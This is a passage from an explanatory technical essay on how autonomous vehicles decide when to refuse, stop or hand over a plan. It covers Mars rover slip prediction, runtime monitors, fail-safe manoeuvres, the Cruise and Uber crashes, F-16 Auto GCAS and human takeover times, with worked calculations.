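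This measurement covers only the ground the rover has just crossed. ENav and ACE assess the ground ahead, but only by its shape. The researchers trained a neural network to try to predict slip from images of that ground. They had 43,000 images from 45 km of driving, along with the slip, tilt, suspension angles and accelerations the rover recorded when it drove over the ground shown.

High slip is rare in this data, since the rover's drivers and ENav do their best to avoid it. A network trained simply to guess the slip value would do well by always guessing a low one. The researchers therefore trained theirs to sort patches of ground by how much the rover had slipped on them, and to separate these from rocks and ripples that it had avoided. A small second network then estimates three values for each pixel: q10, q50 and q90, below which the slip should fall 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. The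 hazard score is

max(q90 − q10, q50).

Ground gets a bad score either because the network predicts a lot of slip or because its prediction is uncertain. For example, if it predicts a median slip of 0.10 but a range from 0.05 to 0.45, the score is 0.40.

On 35 sols that the network had not seen in training, it achieved an AUROC of 0.874. This means that if someone picked one hazardous and one safe pixel at random, the hazardous one would have the worse score 87.4% of the time. The best competing method reached 0.816. At the chosen threshold, 83.5% of the pixels that the network flagged were hazardous (its precision), and it flagged 69.5% of all hazardous pixels (its recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was

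2 × 0.835 × 0.695 / (0.835 + 0.695) = 0.758.

These scores are useful to a planner that ranks paths, but a gate that relied on them would miss three in ten hazardous pixels. The scores also cover more than slip, because protruding rocks counted as hazards along with the worst tenth of the slip readings, and ENav can already detect rocks by their height. On slip alone, the network's ranking had a correlation of 0.721 with the measured ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match.

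In the trial, the test rover ran a modified version of Perseverance's flight software, with the network on a separate computer. It drove around several boulders, although the network had learned only from pictures of Mars. The ground was mostly flat, so the trial tested whether the software could avoid large rocks, but not whether it could recognise a slippery slope.

Even a much better estimate of this kind would not be a worst-case bound, because the real slip would still exceed a perfectly accurate q90 one time in ten. The network's training data also covers only the kinds of ground that somebody was willing to drive on. A site like Troy is the most worrying case, because if a thin crust looks like firm soil, the network could predict low slip with a narrow range and so give the ground a good score. *OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026), which uses a general-purpose vision-language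 model to plan paths, acknowledges that a camera can't directly measure slip or how much weight the ground will bear, since appearance is only a proxy for these properties.

*Learning to Drive on Mars* adds the network's score to ENav's existing costs, and ACE still checks the resulting paths. The paper also adds a fault that stops the rover if it tries to enter an area whose average score is too high. The network can therefore make the rover more cautious about sand without weakening the check on tilt and clearance. It may cause some unnecessary detours, since about a sixth of what it flags is safe.

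### Raising the limits on the crater rim

A tilt limit is a simple way to prevent slip without predicting it. ENav's original limit of 16° came from Scarecrow's tests in pure sand. The limit assumes the worst case, that any slope might be pure sand, which is sensible for a rover that can't recognise sand. It allowed nearly all of the driving on the crater floor for three years, but it ruled out much of the route to the rim.

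Maimone and colleagues report that the engineers changed ENav's limits after many randomised simulations indicated that the changes would not affect its overall performance. The climb to the rim was then the first time any Mars rover attempted slopes above 20° with autonomous navigation. The engineers also introduced "slip tables", which let the rover keep driving autonomously with slip limits above 50%.

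A 16° limit would keep the rover off most slippery slopes, but also off many firm ones. Raising the limit lets the rover try these slopes, but it then relies on slip measurements to stop it if the wheels lose their grip. This is reasonable for Perseverance, which measures slip about once a metre, but the rover detects the slip only once its wheels are on the slope, instead of avoiding the slope in advance. The simulations can't fully justify the new limits, because their results depend on which soils the engineers included.

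Two slopes on the way up gave very different results. On the Summerland Trail, whose loose soil had surprised the planners, many drives ended early in September and October 2024 even with the higher slip limits. The drivers eventually got the rover up by driving across the slope or backwards until it reached the northern side, where rocks showed through the soil. At a site called Midtoya, the rover slipped by more than 94% on slopes of about 20°. The rocks there were small and loose, and the science team gave up on its target and went elsewhere. Nothing broke in either place, so the slip measurement worked as intended, but it took a number of failed drives to learn what the slopes were made of.

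Like any gate, a slip limit can stop a harmless drive or allow a dangerous one. Spirit's team first set the limit at about 40%, but the rover stopped too often, so they raised it until the rover would stop only when it was making almost no progress. On one drive after that, Spirit stopped at 90% slip with its wheels dug in by nearly half their diameter, about as deep as Opportunity's had been in the ripple. Two rocks were close to falling into the hollow wheels, and a rock that had jammed a wheel a few months earlier had taken a week to remove. A 40% limit might have stopped the rover before it dug in so far, but it would also have ended many harmless drives on that hill.

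### A camera with nothing to track

A safety check that relies on measured slip depends on visual odometry, which needs visible features on the ground. Maimone and colleagues report that visual odometry succeeded 99.83% of the time on Perseverance. But 34 of the failures, or 42% of the mission's total, happened on 75 m of featureless ground near the top of the rim, less than 0.2% of the distance driven. The figures imply about one measurement per metre, so roughly four in ten failed on this stretch.

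An average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to what happens on unusual ground. Failures there cluster because the same bland surface causes them all. If they were independent, the rover would almost never have two in a row, and an engineer could safely ignore a single missed measurement. A proof that assumes "at most one failure in any ten measurements" would be valid for nearly the whole mission, but its assumption would not hold on those 75 m.

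The same weakness ended the mission of the Ingenuity helicopter, which travelled to Mars with Perseverance. Its navigation software tracked features on the ground with a downward-looking camera, and engineers had designed the software for flat terrain with plenty of texture, such as pebbles. This was more than enough for the five test flights NASA had planned. But by its 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024, Ingenuity was over steep sand ripples with very few features to track.

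The flight was a short vertical hop. NASA's investigators found that about 20 seconds after take-off, the software no longer had enough features to track. Its main purpose at that point was to estimate the helicopter's speed, so that Ingenuity would land slowly and almost vertically. In the scenario the investigators consider most likely, errors in the estimate made it land at high horizontal speed on the slope of a ripple. It suddenly pitched and rolled, which overloaded the spinning rotor blades. All four snapped, and Ingenuity never flew again.

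Nothing in this account suggests that the controller's equations were wrong. A perfectly verified controller would have failed in the same way if its proof assumed an accurate speed estimate. That assumption was reasonable for the planned flights, and the helicopter had survived 71 flights. But the mission had moved to a different kind of ground, and the team could not replace the helicopter's navigation camera.

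### Proving something about a camera

Some researchers try to include the camera in the proof. This is difficult because light, shadow, dirt and weather change the picture a camera takes from a given position, and no equation describes all the possible pictures.

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems using Composition and Unrolling*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) replace the real world with a neural network that takes a position and generates the sort of image the camera would record there. They join this generator to the network that steers the vehicle and to the vehicle's equations of motion, forming one large network that takes a position and outputs the next one. Existing verification tools can compute a reachable set for such a network, and the researchers link several steps together to keep the set from growing more than necessary.

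The new method was tested on an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway and on a car with automatic emergency braking. For the aircraft, an earlier method produced a reachable set 175% larger than the new one did. The car's images contained 24 times as many values as the aircraft's. The earlier method could not prove that any starting position was safe for the car, but the new one made a set-based safety analysis possible.

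The proof covers every image that the generator can produce in the range examined, which testing cannot do. But it doesn't cover real scenes that the generator cannot reproduce. If the generator learned from dry taxiways, the proof doesn't extend to a wet one with reflections. Similarly, a generator trained on pebbly ground for the Ingenuity helicopter could have led to a correct proof that it would land safely on pebbles, but not on other kinds of ground. The method also works only with very small images, far below the resolution of a driverless car's cameras. Instead of assuming that the steering network reads images correctly, the method assumes that the generator can imitate every image that matters, which may be just as hard to check.

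### Other drivers and the vehicle's own software

On the road, a proof also needs assumptions about people, such as how hard the car in front can brake or whether an oncoming driver will stay in lane. A car can detect a violation of these assumptions only once it has begun, which may be too late to prevent a collision if the other driver is a few metres away.

Software can also carry out a correct model incorrectly. Maimone and colleagues describe how, after the Summerland Trail, Perseverance's steering motors repeatedly stopped because their current was too high, although the ground was easy and the wheels weren't pushing against anything. The cause was a settings change the engineers had made to prevent a different fault, in which the brakes engaged too abruptly. As a side effect, the software no longer monitored the motors' movement after releasing them. The engineers solved the problem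 by lengthening the monitoring time to 120 seconds.

They also found a subtle error in how the software tracked the movement of a few motors, and prepared a correction. Such an error could affect the slip check, which compares wheel movement with the pictures. If the tracked movement is wrong, the computed slip is wrong too, even if the formula is correct.

A less obvious gap between proofs and programs is in the arithmetic. A proof about distances and speeds normally uses exact real numbers, while a computer rounds them, so a plan that passes a check by less than the rounding error may not satisfy the proved condition. A set of tools called VeriPhy translates a proved model into machine code and encloses each number in a range that allows for rounding. This greatly reduces what must be assumed about the software, but the other assumptions remain, since correct code can still receive a wrong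 position from a camera.

### Damage that nobody had included

In the case of Curiosity's wheels, a check protected the rover against the wrong dangers. Each wheel is a hollow aluminium cylinder with a skin only 0.75 mm thick. In late 2013 the team noticed that holes and tears were forming much faster than expected. The rover was crossing ground with small, sharp rocks fixed firmly in place, which could not roll aside when the other wheels pushed a wheel against them.

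AutoNav checked for slopes, steps and rough ground that could tilt the rover or catch its body. A sharp rock a few centimetres high caused none of these problems, so the software could correctly approve a path over it under its own criteria. A more accurate height map or a stricter proof of clearance would not have changed the decision.

NASA relied on people as much as software to limit the damage to Curiosity's wheels. The drivers chose gentler routes and photographed the wheels regularly, and engineers wore out similar wheels on Earth to estimate how long Curiosity's would last. In 2017 NASA sent the rover software that adjusts the speed of each wheel as the rover climbs over rocks, which reduces the force on the wheels. Because people had noticed the damage on Curiosity, NASA gave Perseverance wheels with thicker skins and a different tread, so its clearance check has less need to allow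 for punctures.

A similar gap can affect how researchers score their results. In the simulations by Ku and colleagues, a rover succeeds if it reaches a target 10 m away within a minute and stays there. Hitting a rock counts against it only if the collision stops it from making progress, so the rover could scrape past many rocks and still have a high success rate. Their planner also never rules out any ground completely. It assigns a low speed to ground that looks bad, and sends the rover across it if going around would take longer. This is a sensible way to choose among routes, but it gives no protection against a hazard the rover must never touch.

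### Checking the model while driving

Opportunity's slip check compared what the rover did with what its drivers expected. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed for formally verified models, derives such checks from the model. At regular intervals, the resulting monitor tests whether the model allows the vehicle to move from its previous measured state to its current one. Solving the equations of motion on board could take too long, so a computer reduces the test to a few inequalities in advance and proves that whenever they hold, the movement fits the model.

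Suppose a proof about a rover assumes that slip never exceeds 40%. If the wheels turn through a distance d in a straight line, the progress p must satisfy

0.6d ≤ p ≤ d.

On the autumn 2005 drive, Opportunity should have moved at least 3 m by the time its wheels had turned through 5 m. It had moved about 2.8 m, so the monitor would have raised an alarm. For such a simple model, ModelPlex would produce the same check that the rover's drivers wrote by hand. It is more useful for models with many variables, where a person could easily leave out a condition that the proof depends on.

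This kind of monitor checks a movement after it has happened. Mitsch and Platzer also use a controller monitor, which tests a command before the vehicle carries it out. If the planner or its software proposes a command outside the model, the monitor can replace it with a fallback manoeuvre that the proof covers. The alarm worked this way in Strauss and Mitsch's test with a faulty car controller, and it came while there was still time to brake. The car moved exactly as the model described, and only the commands were wrong.

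A prediction monitor adds an allowance for small differences between the model and the world. For example, a rover might be driving across a slope with a keep-out zone 0.4 m below it, and the model might allow for up to 0.3 m of downhill drift before the next check. Without an allowance, the command passes. If the engineers add a 0.2 m allowance, the total is 0.5 m, and the monitor rejects the command while the rover is still at a safe distance.

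Once the world differs from the model by more than the allowance, a monitor can do much less. It can raise an alarm and start the fallback manoeuvre, but the proof that the fallback is safe relies on the same model. ModelPlex guarantees a safe fallback only if the deviation stays within a known limit. Stopping was a good choice for Opportunity because sand doesn't move, but nobody could guarantee that it could back out again. Ingenuity was in the air when its tracking failed. An alarm would have flagged the speed estimate as unreliable, but Ingenuity needed that estimate to land safely.

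The monitor also needs reliable measurements of its own. Maimone, Cheng and Matthies, in *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, credit the technique with letting the rovers detect and correct for unforeseen slip. On featureless ground, rovers lose that ability. When Perseverance's pictures failed near the rim, the rover lost both its position estimate and its way of checking for slip. An independent measurement would help. Biesiadecki and colleagues point out that a slipping wheel almost always sinks, which a camera aimed at the wheels or their tracks could detect.

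### Does it help to know what you assumed?

Critics of formal methods can fairly object that these failures had causes the equations left out. The hard part was finding out what the ground was like, and a proof doesn't help with that. It might do harm if people read "proved safe" as a claim about the vehicle rather than the model.

Defenders of proofs reply that every way of approving a plan depends on assumptions, and that a proof at least requires engineers to write them down. The vehicle can test a written assumption such as "slip stays below 40%" every few metres. Relying on a driving record assumes that the next stretch of ground resembles the previous ones, which is much harder to test. On the Summerland Trail the resemblance was misleading, and the slip measurements showed this within a few drives.

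The reply is strongest for assumptions about motion, where the vehicle can measure the relevant quantity soon enough to act. Opportunity's later drives support it, because after the slip check the rover still ran into soft sand but never again spent five weeks in it. The reply is weaker for Spirit's crust, because no instrument on board could measure the crust's strength from a distance. It fails for Curiosity's wheels, because a proof includes only the assumptions that its equations use. Clearance equations don't involve the thickness of a wheel's skin, so listing every assumption in them would not have turned up one about the skin.

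## When refusing or stopping is itself dangerous

Refusing a plan protects a vehicle only if the vehicle has something safer to do instead. Most of the gates described so far rely on a fallback manoeuvre that ends in a stop. But a vehicle can stop too late, or in a place where standing still is more dangerous than driving on.

### Stopping before contact

The usual standard for a safe stop is passive safety, which *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) defines as the robot being able to stop fully before it touches an obstacle. If everything that moves follows this rule, there are no collisions. If somebody careless runs into the robot, it is standing still, which keeps the impact small.

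Suppose a delivery robot travels at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs one second and 1 m to stop. A pedestrian walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.5 m in that second, so the robot has to start braking while they are still 2.5 m apart. The pedestrian may then walk into the stationary robot, which passive safety does not rule out.

A vehicle that brakes too late enters an inevitable collision state, from which every action open to it ends in a crash. For example, a car is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) down a narrow street that a lorry has blocked. If the car can brake at 7.5 m/s² at most, it needs

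15² / (2 × 7.5) = 15 m

to stop. If it is only 12 m from the lorry and has no room to steer round, it will hit the lorry whatever it does. With full braking, it still arrives at √(15² − 2 × 7.5 × 12) ≈ 6.7 m/s, 1.1 seconds later. During that time the car hasn't touched anything, but a gate can only make the crash milder.

Fail-safe trajectories have to end in a safe state because a plan can be collision-free and still leave the car unable to avoid a crash afterwards. If a stationary lorry is 20 m ahead and the planner proposes to hold 15 m/s for one second, the car finishes the plan 5 m short of the lorry but needs 15 m to stop.

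*Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) treats avoiding inevitable collision states and passive safety as the same. They are the same only if being hit while standing still doesn't count as a collision. A car stalled in front of an approaching train is passively safe because it is at rest, but it is also in an inevitable collision state.

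A stationary machine can sometimes protect itself by moving. *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) describes tests in which a dummy attached to a 9 kg sliding weight pushed against a robot at rest. The robot detected the contact and moved about half a metre in the direction of the push. However, a robot that accelerated away too quickly would tip over.

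### Where a stationary vehicle is safe

Nothing on Mars is likely to run into a stationary rover, so even GESTALT's frequent refusals cost the earlier rovers mainly time.

Stopping on a motorway can be dangerous because the safety of the people in the stationary car then depends on how hard other drivers brake. Suppose a driverless car has stopped in its lane just beyond a bend, and a driver doing 30 m/s (108 km/h) first sees it from 100 m away. The driver takes a second to react and travels 30 m in that time. If he then brakes at 4 m/s², he hits the stationary car at √(30² − 2 × 4 × 70) ≈ 18 m/s, or 66 km/h. At 8 m/s² he would stop with about 14 m to spare.

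If a car stops on a railway crossing, an approaching train may not be able to brake in time. A train travelling at 25 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs more than 300 m to stop, and it can't swerve. A car already on the tracks therefore has to drive off them, even if its software is unsure about something on the far side. If the car is going to refuse to cross, it should do so before it reaches the tracks, where it can wait until there is room to clear them completely.

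In April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. It slowed down but drove in, and the flood swept it away (The Washington Times, 2026). According to the recall documents quoted in ABC13's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), Waymo's cars "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane on faster roads. Slowing down is a reasonable compromise for an uncertain obstacle, since a full stop exposes the car to traffic behind it. Here it only delayed the car's entry into the water, where stopping could no longer protect it.

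Waymo (2026) first responded by moving the refusal earlier, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars out of conditions in which they were more likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. The cars should less often have to choose between stopping in traffic and driving on, though these changes don't make them better at recognising deep water.

### The freezing robot

In a dense crowd, a robot can often stop safely but then find no way to start again. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described this "freezing robot problem" in 2010. It arises because the further ahead the robot predicts, the larger the regions where people might be, as with the reachable sets of cars.

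Suppose a row of people is walking towards a robot 0.6 m wide, with 2 m of space between neighbours. If each person could drift up to 0.3 m per second to either side, the gap that the robot can count on after t seconds is

2 − 0.6t metres.

After 2.3 seconds, the gap between the regions where the people could be is too narrow for the robot. If the robot would take four seconds to reach the row of people, the regions overlap by then and leave no gap. Every path therefore fails the check, although the robot could probably pass between the people easily.

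Better predictions would solve this example but not the whole problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone else will walk, since people walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap. They would move apart for the robot, as they do for each other, but a robot that predicts each person separately doesn't account for this. Trautman and Krause proposed predicting everyone's movements together, including the robot's own, so that the prediction allows for people making room.

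Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Frozone*, describe a later method that predicts where pedestrians will walk and marks a zone where the robot could freeze or get in their way. The robot then steers round this zone, limiting how sharply it turns so that its sensors don't lose sight of the people nearby. In difficult scenarios, they report over 80% less freezing than with earlier methods, and success rates up to 50% higher. They tested the method in simulation and on real robots indoors.

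Planning on cooperation is risky, because someone looking at a phone may not step aside. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* therefore keeps passive safety as a second layer. The robot can plan on the behaviour it expects, but it must still be able to stop if people do something else. Cars have the same problem when merging into heavy traffic, where a gap often opens only after the car has begun to move over.

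### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Cruise, a driverless taxi company mostly owned by General Motors, had given its cars several fallback manoeuvres. A car that had a serious fault but could still drive would pull over. If it had lost part of its main driving system, it would slow gradually while avoiding places such as intersections. Only a car that had lost the whole system would stop quickly in its lane. After a collision, the software also had to choose between pulling over and staying where it was.

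On 2 October 2023, a Cruise autonomous car in San Francisco selected the wrong action. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. A woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The impact threw her into the Cruise car's path.

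| Time relative to the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits the woman |
| 1.17 s before | She separates from the Nissan |
| 0.78 s before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0.25 s before | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s after | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s after | It starts moving again |
| 5.8 s after | It detects a fault and starts an immediate stop |
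| 8.8 s after | It comes to rest for good |

Exponent calculated that the car would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact to avoid it. So if braking was the only option, the car entered an inevitable collision state at about the moment the woman landed in its lane. Exponent concludes that a human driver would probably have hit her too, because people usually take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

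It also says that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with its own figures, which put that collision more than two seconds before the car's last chance to brake in time. The software had considered whether she or the Nissan would enter the car's path, but not whether the Nissan might hit her. Exponent lists this as a contributing factor.

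The second movement was a failure of the fallback manoeuvre. The software used the last tracked position of the object the car had hit to determine which side of the car had been in the collision. Just before the impact, the relevant laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore wrongly placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

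The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact like this one, to stop in the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software didn't classify the position as a suitable place to stop. The car drove forward about 20 feet (6 m), at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman underneath.

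One of the car's side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and didn't classify or track them. It finally stopped the car because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which it treated as a fault. The pull-over was a new plan and needed its own gate, including a check that nobody was under the car. Exponent says an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

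The recall covered 950 vehicles. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company changed the collision detection software so that a car in the same situation would stay still. It estimated that the original fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A developer could therefore test a car for several million miles without seeing the fault. At the estimated rate, such a fault would cause between 3 and 27 of these collisions over the 271 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven.

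Cruise commissioned both investigations. Koopman (2024), who reconstructed the events from the two reports, notes that safety engineering practices were outside their scope. Smith (2024) adds that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, closed its own investigation in January 2025, after the recall and after Cruise had ceased operations (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

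### An aircraft that cannot stop

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback manoeuvre has to keep it flying. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over when the pilot is about to fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. This can happen when the pilot is disoriented or distracted, or loses consciousness in a hard turn. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

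Auto GCAS checks the fallback manoeuvre, so it doesn't need to know what the pilot plans to do. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. The pilot keeps control until waiting any longer would bring the recovery path too close to the ground, and then the computer flies the recovery. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) calls this kind of supervision runtime assurance. Like Simplex, it also works with complex controllers in place of a pilot.

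Fighter Sweep describes a case in which the system took over from a student pilot at a height of 8,760 feet and a speed of 652 knots, or 335 m/s. A simplified calculation shows how much height an aircraft needs at that speed. In a 45° dive it loses about 237 m every second. Gravity works against the pull-up, so a 5 g pull bends the flight path at roughly 4 g, in a curve with a radius of

335² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 2,860 m.

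Levelling out from a 45° dive takes 2,860 m × (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 840 m of height. If the aircraft first needs a second to roll upright, the total is about 1,080 m, plus any safety buffer the designers add.

Having the system act three seconds earlier, about 700 m higher in this dive, would be more cautious, but fighter pilots dive towards the ground on purpose, and many would still be planning to pull up themselves. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) warns that premature activations disrupt pilots' work and reduce their trust in the system. It defines a nuisance-free activation as one whose recovery path comes close to the safety buffer but doesn't enter it, so the system has to wait until the last moment.

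Pilots' trust in Auto GCAS matters because they can switch it off. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists requirements that pilots be able to turn the system off, interrupt a recovery and select the level of protection. A larger safety margin could cause more crashes if it led to needless activations and pilots responded by turning the system off. The system must also stay inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and whenever a subsystem it depends on has failed.

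Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If real emergencies resemble the tests, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.18% per recovery, with 95% confidence. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. The company's Israeli head gave these totals as minimums when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system (JNS, *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*). AFRL, the US Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in this type of accident.

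Lockheed Martin gives no matching count of crashes that Auto GCAS failed to prevent, and individual crashes are hard to classify. In December 2020, an F-16 pilot had GPS trouble, entered cloud and flew into the ground in Michigan. The U.S. Air Force accident board (2021) blamed the pilot's failure to recover from spatial disorientation, one of the dangers Auto GCAS is meant to address. But the crash counts as a failure of Auto GCAS only if the system was installed and working, and the board's finding about the pilot doesn't show whether it was.

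The system was clearly unavailable in another crash, in South Korea. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 had a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after take-off. Its inertial navigation, Auto GCAS and other systems failed soon afterwards. Auto GCAS needs an accurate position to compare the flight path with the terrain, and an automatic manoeuvre based on a wrong position could itself cause a crash. Keeping it inactive after such a failure is sensible, but a disoriented pilot can then lose this protection along with the instruments.

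### Who pays for each error

A simple rule for setting a gate's threshold is to refuse a plan when its expected harm is greater than the harm of refusing it. If the plan has a probability p of causing harm H, and refusing costs C, the gate should refuse when

p > C / H.

For a rover with 1,000 useful days left, refusing a plan is worth a one-day delay if the plan carries more than a 0.1% risk of losing the rover. Suppose a needless stop does one ten-thousandth of the harm of hitting somebody on a quiet street, but a fiftieth in a motorway lane. A car should stop on the street if the risk of hitting somebody is above 0.01%, but on the motorway only if it is above 2%. These ratios are invented, but they show why the same threshold can be too cautious in one place and too permissive in another.

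The rule also assumes that whoever sets the threshold cares equally about the harm from wrongly refusing a plan and the harm from wrongly accepting one. This is roughly true on Mars, where the mission loses a day if the gate refuses a safe path and may lose the rover if it accepts a dangerous one. An F-16 pilot also directly bears the consequences of both errors, and can turn Auto GCAS off if it interferes too often.

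On the road, wrongly rejecting a plan and wrongly accepting one can harm different people. Needless stops delay passengers, endanger the drivers behind, and lose the developer fares and goodwill. When a gate accepts a dangerous plan, the person hurt may be a pedestrian who never agreed to take part. A developer therefore notices false rejections every day and has a commercial reason to reduce them, as Uber did when it delayed hard braking in its test cars to avoid reacting to false alarms.

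Regulators can make the developer bear more of the consequences of a dangerous error. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit 22 days after the collision and accused the company of not disclosing the pull-over. Cruise stopped its whole driverless fleet two days later. Waymo temporarily suspended its service in San Antonio after the flood there, according to TTNews (2026), so the extra caution also left passengers without the service.

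## What a human can do when the delay is longer than the danger

A person can stop a dangerous movement only if the command arrives while the vehicle still has room to act on it. The signal has to reach the person, who has to notice the hazard and decide what to do. Then the command has to travel back and the vehicle has to carry it out. An override is useful only if

t_signal + t_notice + t_decide + t_return + t_act < t_hazard,

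where t_hazard is the time in which the vehicle would reach the hazard if it carried on unchanged.

Researchers usually measure noticing and deciding together, as a takeover time. It runs from a warning, or from the moment a hazard appears, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies and found a mean of 2.72 seconds.

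Suppose somebody in a control room supervises a car driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and the signal takes 0.15 seconds each way. If the car brakes at 7.5 m/s², it needs 15 m to stop. It would otherwise have covered that distance in one second, so t_act is 1 s. The total is

0.15 + 2.72 + 0.15 + 1 = 4.02 s, or about 60 m at 15 m/s.

If a stationary obstacle comes into view less than 60 m away, an average supervisor can't prevent the collision by braking. The vehicle covers almost 41 m of that distance while the supervisor reacts and only 4.5 m while the signal travels, so a faster network would help very little.

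The balance is different on the Moon and on Mars:

| Vehicle | Speed | Signal, both ways | Average takeover time | Distance covered before the vehicle responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 15 m/s | 0.3 s | 2.72 s | 45 m |
| Slow rover on the Moon | 0.5 m/s | 2.6 s | 2.72 s | 2.7 m |
| Perseverance at top speed | 2 m per minute | 8–48 min | 2.72 s | 16–96 m |

A person on Earth can drive a slow lunar rover, as Soviet teams did with the two Lunokhod rovers in the early 1970s. On Mars, the signal delay alone rules out an override in most cases, as the earlier calculation showed. For road vehicles, the main limit is human reaction time.

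### How much takeover times vary

A supervisor who is quick enough on average will still be too late some of the time. The average reaction times that Zhang and colleagues collected ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experiments. The mean was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency, partly because people respond more slowly when they have more time. Conditions that slowed people down also made their reactions less predictable.

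Takeover time depended heavily on what the person was doing beforehand. People who were holding a device, such as a phone, took 3.61 seconds on average, which would increase the distance in the example from 60 m to about 74 m. Practice also helped, and people responded one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. This is a problem for very reliable vehicles, because their supervisors may be facing a real emergency for the first time.

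Warnings also help, though it is unclear how much. Zhang and colleagues found that people reacted 0.58 seconds sooner with a warning than without one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, gives a much larger effect, a reduction of 64.7%. In a handful of studies, people responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual signal.

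These figures may be too low for a remote supervisor. Nearly all the studies put participants at the wheel of a driving simulator, and they measured the time to the first action but not whether it was correct. Understanding the traffic well enough to choose correctly can take much longer. The British review *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* cites response times of 3 to 20 seconds, and in 20 seconds the example car would travel 300 m.

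Some direct evidence on remote drivers comes from a trial with a self-driving 40-tonne lorry in north-east England. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024) reports that a reading task slowed the drivers' reactions by an average of 5.3 seconds when the vehicle needed help. If a supervisor of the example car were slowed equally, the car would need about 140 m instead of 60 m.

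### The Uber crash in Tempe

Putting the supervisor inside the vehicle removes the signal delay, but the person still has to watch the road. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An employee was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

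| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | no prediction |
| 5.2 | unknown object | nowhere |
| 4.2 | vehicle | nowhere |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object by turns | along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | bicycle | nowhere |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
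| 1.5 | unknown object | nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, and the software tracked her until the crash. But whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never registered her steady movement across the road. The software also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

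The software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. During that second, the software was meant to check the hazard while the operator took over if necessary, but it did not warn her that the delay had begun.

When the one-second delay ended, braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the crash. The software was designed not to brake hard in that case, even to soften the impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

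The one-second suppression of braking probably mattered less than the software's late recognition of the danger. By a simple calculation, the car would have hit at about 18 mph if it had braked at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph. The software needed to recognise the danger earlier or be allowed to brake much more sharply.

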